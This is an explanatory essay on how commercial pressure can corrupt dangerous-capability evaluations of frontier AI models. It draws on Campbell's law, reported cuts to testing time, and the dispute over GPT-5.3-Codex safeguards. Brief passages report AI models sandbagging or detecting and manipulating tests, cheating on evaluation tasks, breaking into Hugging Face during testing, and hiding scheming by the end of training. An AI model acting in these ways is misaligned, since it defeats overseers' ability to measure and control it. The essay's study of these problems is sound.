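# How high-stakes use corrupts dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

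## Capability tests that decide releases, and Campbell's warning about such measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during development and before release. The results help them decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and, in the gravest cases, whether to keep developing it.

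In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. This is now known as Campbell's law. He had schools, police forces and job offices in mind, but the law fits AI companies' tests well. Their numerical results affect valuable products, and the company that wants to release the model usually runs the test. Most of the evidence on how far this has happened with AI tests dates from 2024 to 2026, and some of it counts against his argument.

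### From a threat scenario to a decision

Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act now build on them.

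An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, a plausible way a model could lead to disaster. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the disaster must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one of the company's scenarios, a person with basic technical training uses a model's help to make a known biological weapon that they could not make alone. OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the scenario, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or other action. A model reaches this threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

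Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, since that would mean letting novices try to build one. Testers use proxy tasks instead. OpenAI's tasks cover five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Other tasks check whether the model can operate tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. A company must then infer from the results whether the model would help a novice, and it could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

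Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on getting a model to show its full ability. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a test on the ordinary product may measure the refusals and miss the underlying knowledge. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The company still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better techniques after release. Google DeepMind likewise concedes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk.

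OpenAI compares the scores from its automated tests with cut-offs, set in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The scores go into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If they fall below the cut-offs, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. It may also ask for a slower and more expensive study, such as laboratory work with human participants or an assessment by a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. The group weighs all the evidence and is not bound by the scores. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. Most of the problems arise with rule-outs, which are findings that a model has not reached a threshold.

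What a company must do after a positive finding depends on the capability levels it has defined. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's own rule is to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

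Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant risks. Each critical level has an alert threshold set below it to give early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine the model more closely and plan a response, usually safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk for development and release.

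Anthropic's AI Safety Levels began in 2023 as packages of safeguards, one for each step up in capability. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next package in place in time. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels now describe only the safeguards on existing models. The policy still includes capability thresholds, in a table beside the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

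A company that reads a test result as "High" or "Critical" can expect to delay training and spend more on computing, as a case from August 2026 suggests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in preparation. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded more firmly that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Between those two dates, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also made a monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which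 required roughly 20 percent more computing. The Astra finding was only part of the reason, since another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

### Campbell's two laws

Campbell studied how to tell whether social programmes work. Near the end of his paper, he states two "pessimistic laws" in a single sentence. The first is that an indicator faces more "corruption pressures" the more a society uses it to make decisions. The second is that a heavily used indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it tracks. A police force that doctors its statistics but otherwise works as before illustrates only the first law. The second also applies when officers change how they police for the sake of the statistics. Campbell offers the laws for "at least" the United States and calls his evidence "predominantly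 anecdotal", a caveat people often leave out when they call his claim a law.

Campbell's first example compares vote counts and census figures in Chicago. Voting was protected by elaborate precautions, while the census had few, and anyone who wanted to could evade them. Yet people in the region trusted the census more than the vote counts, and Campbell thinks they were right. He attributes the difference to how much depended on each count. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made so little use of the census that for decades they neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each one. The comparison is suggestive, but Campbell gives no measure of error for either count, relying instead on their reputations and his own judgment that those reputations were deserved.

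In Campbell's police example, some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, and put pressure on those with low rates. Drawing on a 1966 study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell says that officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only once they had solved the crime. Nobody else kept a record of complaints, so outsiders could hardly check. He then describes how the measure also distorted sentencing through plea-bargaining, the practice of agreeing a charge and a sentence in return for a guilty plea. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the department's figures. The more he confessed to, the better his deal, and Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

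Campbell considers an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, a very clear case of a measure corrupted by its use. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this on philosophical grounds, arguing that they had achieved the agreed goal of a higher score on that test and that the contract did not define learning in any other way. Most observers thought it a scandal. Campbell still writes that achievement tests may be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but he thinks they stop being good indicators when the score becomes the purpose of the teaching.

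Campbell also reports what he calls a rumour about remedial education in general. Programmes that are paid or praised for raising scores can show a larger gain if the starting scores are low. Some had reportedly run their first test, the pretest, in a way that made scores as low as possible. Others had reportedly admitted only the pupils with the lowest pretest scores. Some of those pupils had merely had a bad day and would do better next time without any teaching, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

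Two of Campbell's other cases show that pressure can corrupt even hard, checkable numbers. During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe, so the US military switched to a deliberately conservative, verifiable measure and counted only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by this count, which gave soldiers a reason to produce bodies. Campbell links that incentive to the massacre of civilians at My Lai. Soviet planners had several measures that summarized a factory's output well until they made each one an official goal. A nail factory then made its largest nails when it was judged by weight and its smallest when it was judged by number.

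Campbell also predicted that survey respondents would soon know, before answering, how officials meant to use their answers, and would be given the results. In politically alert communities, he thought, a survey would then become something like an election. Local organisations would campaign for the answers they wanted, and some would attempt the equivalent of stuffing the ballot box. Interviewers' own leanings would matter more, published results from earlier surveys would sway later respondents, and people would exaggerate their complaints. He still thought such surveys would be useful with proper safeguards, which he believed had yet to be developed. His forecast matters for AI because companies increasingly need human judgment to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds now took assessments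 "more subjective than we would like", and it had drawn on a survey of its own staff to rule out that threshold for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

### What Campbell proposed to do about it

Campbell's remedies take up barely a page of the paper, and they come from asking how people had caught the corruption in his examples. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found it. In a later experiment with contractors in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell wanted to build such features into the system of evaluation rather than rely on luck. An outside evaluator may be neutral, while a teachers' union presumably had its own reasons for wanting to catch private contractors cheating, a difference he does not dwell on. In AI, third-party evaluators now play a role similar to the Texarkana evaluator's. It is harder to find a counterpart to the Seattle union, a body with real access and an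 interest in finding that the model is dangerous.

Campbell also proposed studying indicators that seemed to resist distortion, and named the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak model because, by his account, it stayed uncorrupted while politicians ignored it. The cost-of-living index is a better one, because Campbell lists it elsewhere among the figures regularly used in political decisions and still regards it as relatively immune, though he did not say what protected it. If he is right about both its use and its immunity, heavy use does not have to corrupt a measure, and the way an institution produces the measure makes a difference.

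Campbell's last suggestion was to use several indicators at once and admit that each is imperfect. He wrote that many commentators, including himself, assumed this would help, but that V. F. Ridgway, the author of a pessimistic 1956 essay on performance measures, doubted it. The Soviet nail example doesn't settle the question, because each goal did its damage when it was the official one. AI companies already follow the advice in part. OpenAI's committee looks at automated scores, expert opinion and sometimes laboratory studies. But someone has to weigh this evidence, and a committee that wants to release a model can skew the weighing as easily as it can skew a score.

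Earlier in the paper, Campbell gave two other pieces of advice. When the judgments of staff and clients contradict the numbers, he would treat the numbers as suspect until someone understands the discrepancy. Both sources can be wrong, but researchers tend to forget this about the numbers. He also urged evaluators to judge programmes, never individual people, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to. This second piece of advice hardly transfers to AI, because even though a capability evaluation judges a product, the product's release may decide the fortunes of the company that runs the test.

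### Goodhart's law is a different claim

People often treat Campbell's law and Goodhart's law as one idea. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

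Goodhart's claim is that a correlation may fail once it is used for control, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the quantity of money in an economy has moved with prices for decades. When the central bank starts to steer the quantity of money, banks and borrowers adapt, and the old relation may fail even though every published figure is accurate. Campbell was concerned with people who have a stake in the figure. He adds that the pressure to corrupt it grows with the importance of the decision, and that this pressure also harms the activity being measured.

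A hypothetical AI case shows how the problem Goodhart described can occur without the one Campbell described. Suppose that scores on a set of biology questions have been a fair guide to how much a model would help a weapon maker. A developer then trains its next model to do badly on questions of that type. The score falls, but the model can still give the same help when users ask in other ways. Everyone has reported the score honestly, but it no longer tracks the model's ability to help, as Goodhart would expect. Now suppose that managers shorten the test because a high score would delay the launch. Here the stakes have changed how the test is run, which is Campbell's subject. A better set of questions would help in the first case but do little in the second.

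### Why a low score pays

Everyone involved in a school exam wants a high score, but a company usually gains from a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation, because it avoids the cost of safeguards and a delay to its product. These evaluations therefore resemble the rumoured pretests more than the Texarkana finals, and corrupting them would look different from cheating on an exam. Someone who wants to raise a score dishonestly has to take active steps, such as obtaining the questions and teaching the answers, while someone who wants a low score can simply do less. Fewer attempts, careless prompts, missing tools or a shorter test will each lower the result without anyone falsifying anything.

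Passing a dangerous capability test is also stronger evidence than failing one. A model that writes a working attack on a secure system has shown that it can, unless the answer had leaked into its training data. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out, and an outsider who reads only the score cannot tell which. This is what OpenAI's remark that elicitation gives a lower bound means in practice. It is also why, when testers conclude that a model lacks a capability, the effort they put into eliciting it matters as much as the score.

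Crime statistics may be the closest parallel in Campbell's paper, since officials want low crime rates just as AI developers want low scores on dangerous capability tests. He reports that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime rate, because police left some crimes unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories. In AI evaluation, weak elicitation would correspond to leaving crimes unrecorded, and changing the threshold or the reading of a result would correspond to reclassifying them.

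The comparison has limits. The company wants a model that is strong in the product but below the threshold in the test, and the same programming skill can serve a paying customer or an attacker. Investors may also welcome a finding of dangerous capability as a sign that the model is powerful, so the incentive toward low scores is strong but not uniform. Unlike a crime figure, a model might also lower its own score. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. The second kind is a more serious worry when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its own recommendation on misaligned AI, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

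### Telling corruption from error

A measure can be corrupted in Campbell's sense without anyone lying. One of his examples is an employment office whose managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, though every placement they reported may have been real.

Corruption of an AI company's evaluations would show up as a change that the stakes explain. Someone may alter the test, the effort at elicitation, the threshold or the interpretation of a score once the result has begun to matter. Or the company may rearrange its training, schedule or releases to suit the number. The people who made the change, or their employer, should also have stood to gain from it. Neither a motive nor a changed measure proves much alone, because a company that tests its own product nearly always has a motive,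 and testers in a young science ought to revise their methods. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of comprehensive testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often at the expense of testing well. The change reduced the company's workload, and it may also have produced better tests. The case for corruption is stronger when the change makes a low finding more likely, when it comes just before a launch or just after an awkward result, and when the stated reason would not have persuaded anyone if less had been at stake.

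Ordinary measurement error, at least in its simple form, looks different from corruption. Campbell borrows a distinction from older psychology between variable error, which scatters results in both directions, and constant error, or bias, which pushes them the same way each time. If a model scores 40 percent on one run and 46 percent on the next, that is variable error and isn't evidence of anyone's motives. Constant error is harder to interpret because honest people produce it too. The Chicago census made a serious, one-sided error by missing many young black men, but Campbell still trusted it more than the vote count because he saw little pressure on anyone to get the census wrong.

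In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they have it write out its reasoning before it answers. Leaving these out lowers scores, which suits a company. But Anthropic disclosed the gaps itself, judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It did not link the omissions to a deadline or to a model near a threshold. On that evidence, they look like a constant error from immature methods. They would look more suspicious if similar gaps kept appearing whenever a model came close to a threshold, or if outside testers with the same access regularly got much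 higher scores.

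## Safety testing cut to days before OpenAI launches

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, was the first major model to go through the company's new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of the three said that "we basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

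A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Both sides therefore confirm the short schedule, but the claim that it spoiled the tests comes from anonymous staff. Two former employees complained of hurried safety work under their own names, but their accounts add little about that week. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, had led a different safety team, and William Saunders had left in February, before the tests began.

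The representative also said the team had planned around the date. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The fallback was a sensible precaution because it made an alarming result easier to act on. But it meant the tests could change which version OpenAI launched without moving the launch date, and any delay in finishing the model would have shortened the testing. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post reported no sign that it should have failed. The case is good evidence that the launch date put pressure on the testing, but it doesn't show that the tests wrongly ruled out a dangerous capability.

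### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months later, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that once took several months. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article at length. Her sources, eight unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's testing, said the tests had become less thorough. People familiar with the matter blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week.

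Criddle's point of comparison was GPT-4, whose testers had six months before its launch in 2023. One of them told her that they discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. An earlier Financial Times article (2023) reports that one tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With add-ons that supplied scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to make it.

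The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline, because the two figures cover different kinds of testing. GPT-4's six months were spent on red-teaming, in which people probe a model by hand for flaws, while the single week the Post reported for GPT-4o was for the Preparedness Framework's own evaluations. Outside red-teamers had access to unfinished versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before launch, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

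Criddle also reported that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for its misuse tests but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. Fine-tuning here means giving a model extra training on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on the record that skipping such tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that its methods were the best it could manage.

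OpenAI was also criticized for testing checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training, and then releasing a later version. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it also said that outside assessors of o3 had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. If so, the complaint is weaker for o3, though testers who get the final candidate a day or two before launch have little time to test it.

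### How long outside testers had

Published access times allow a partial check on the anonymous accounts. miclchen gathered these times with an AI model's help and checked some of the entries. The testers in the table are METR, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two specialist groups, Apollo Research and SecureBio.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
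|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
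| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures support the claim that outside testers get days or a few weeks, but they don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, although Criddle's report would suggest a decrease. The shortest period in the table was for a model from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Many companies disclose no durations, so those in the table may not be typical. Still, every period listed is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

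Companies also sometimes publish safety results after launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports the model's safety tests, on August 8, almost three months after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. A late report doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests, but it prevents outsiders from examining the company's reasoning and finding mistakes in time to affect the launch.

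### What lost time does to a result

A tester who has one week with a new model may spend the first days getting the test to run, because the scaffold that worked for the last model may not suit this one. An unfixed fault in the setup can make a capable model fail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer windows let evaluators debug and re-run their tests and design new ones for the model. With less time, evaluators rely on existing tests and make fewer attempts at each, so they elicit less of what the model can do.

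Testers can gain time by starting before the model is finished, but then they examine a different model from the one released. Training after that point can add abilities that the tests could not have detected. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the company gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. The American and British government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 before release warned that an updated version might give different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Early testing is reasonable if someone repeats the important tests on the final version.

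Odd results also take time to explain. A model may give up on a task it seemed able to do, or pass one by cheating, and someone has to read its work to find out why. METR had time for some of this during its three weeks on GPT-5. It used AI to review the model's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the whole exercise "a big step forward". By contrast, Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 just 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

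Most of these problems lower the score, so a rushed test is biased towards finding no danger. Charnock and colleagues note that more time also reduces false alarms, for instance by giving evaluators more context. But a company has more reason to re-check a high score than a low one, so the errors left uncorrected after a rushed test will tend to understate the danger.

METR acknowledged the limits of its shorter tests. It found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. METR (2025) thought large risks from GPT-4.5 were unlikely, mainly because of what METR understood about current models in general. It did not believe its tests were enough to rule those risks out.

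### Does automation make up for the lost time?

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This argument has some merit, because a computer can run thousands of biology questions or hacking exercises at once, and METR's review of GPT-5 shows that automation can also make a test more thorough. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, and six months isn't a useful standard if most of that time went on work that software now does overnight.

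But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. It helps less in discovering a danger nobody thought to test for, as GPT-4's testers reportedly did after two months, and it can't speed up a laboratory study with human participants. OpenAI's internal efficiencies also don't justify giving less time to outside groups, who use their own methods. OpenAI could have one team run the short automated tests and another spend several months with the same model, then publish both results. If the slower team found nothing more, the company's reply would be convincing. Criddle's article mentions no such comparison.

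By July 2026, some outside testers said they had days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits, which left automated tests waiting in a queue. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one popular hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. As models outgrow the old tests, the same number of days of testing provides less assurance. Two months later, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would get no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's new models.

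### Tests of the final version come too late

Even a long test before launch misses any harm a model does earlier. Companies use new models internally, often long before the public gets them, and sometimes with fewer protections. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies had repeatedly failed to put internal safeguards in place. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in the Axios article that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests.

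The break-in at Hugging Face supports him, because OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A tester who sees only the finished model can't assess those procedures.

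Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes assessing models while they train. When evaluators need the final version, each day of testing delays the release, and assessments during training would remove much of that conflict. They could also catch a model that shows bad aims midway through training but learns to hide them by the end. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether such scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to carry out these assessments itself. In November 2026 it announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI. Earlier testing also brings back the checkpoint problem, because a model may still change after it is assessed. In its discussion of testing across a model's life, UK AISI suggests addressing this by testing at intervals, including after significant changes to a released system.

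*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes protecting testing time more directly, with a legal minimum wait before a company uses a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The minimum would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. The wait would begin when the company filed a digital fingerprint of that exact version with an auditor, so that it couldn't test one version and use another. A company could still waste those days on weak tests, but cutting tests short would no longer let it use the model sooner.

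## Rewriting the thresholds: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

More time for testing achieves little if a company can change what counts as a dangerous result, or what it must do about one. Companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs as their models improved. Some changes made the rules stricter, but critics have objected mainly to those that loosened a burdensome requirement.

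### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, includes a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes it: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework itself, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

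The clause doesn't change the capability thresholds. A model that reaches High still counts as High, but OpenAI may do less about it. A reasonable argument for this is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as other companies release dangerous models, because one more adds little risk when several are already available. The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor is also easy to meet when that competitor is careless.

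Another passage could have a similar effect with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes how other developers guard models of similar capability. This passage does not require OpenAI to acknowledge anything publicly, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. OpenAI defended the two models that later put its rules under most strain, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, on grounds other than that clause.

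The same revision removed persuasion from the list of capabilities OpenAI tracks. The new criteria cover a capability only if its potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company would deal with them through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation risks to voluntary consideration. It also noted that a persuasive model isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers had found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

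OpenAI's explanation relies on its definition of severe harm, which covers only mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Propaganda that swung an election could do great harm without meeting that definition. Leaving persuasion out is defensible for a policy about catastrophes, but OpenAI published the criteria and its decision on persuasion in the same document, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen the criteria first. Whatever further research finds, a capability with no threshold can't delay a release under the framework.

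OpenAI also began to track AI self-improvement separately from Model Autonomy, the broader category that had previously included it. It moved the rest of that category to a list of "research categories", which it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said its account of how such autonomy could lead to disaster was not yet mature enough for full tracking. The decision not to fully track it became important ten months later. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list too, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

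### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, and OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI was cautious about the capability itself, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and could have avoided the finding by waiting for proof.

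The dispute was over which safeguards the finding activated. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework lists safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. A model that is good at hacking might get around OpenAI's own monitoring. The company had several misuse safeguards in place, including automated monitoring and identity checks, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of launching without the misalignment safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

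OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in a note deep in the model's safety report. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and would clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

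Parts of the framework support each side. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column of OpenAI's threshold table that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, so the requirement presumably applies even to models that lack autonomy. In OpenAI's favour, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capability in a tracked category, which suggests that the company had the combination in mind.

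The critics have the better case on the wording. In April 2025, before there was a launch to argue about, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said of the framework, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the dispute.

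OpenAI's reading also depended on long-range autonomy, for which it acknowledged having no robust evaluation or threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a general test of how well a model completes tasks on a computer. Other results in its safety report were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's CAISI saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a test by the security company Irregular.

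This evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy OpenAI said it lacked. But OpenAI admitted it couldn't test for that capability properly, and it still relied on ruling it out to avoid needing a safeguard it didn't yet have. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". The pressure Campbell described may have affected how OpenAI interpreted the rule more than how the model scored.

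Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which were previously voluntary commitments. Whether OpenAI broke the law could therefore depend on how one row in a table is interpreted. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company valued at $730 billion, but a first ruling could still set a precedent.

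Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as they follow it and are honest about it. If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble by amending the framework before the launch. The law therefore gives companies a good reason to clear up ambiguities early, but also a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague.

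### OpenAI starts a second rewrite

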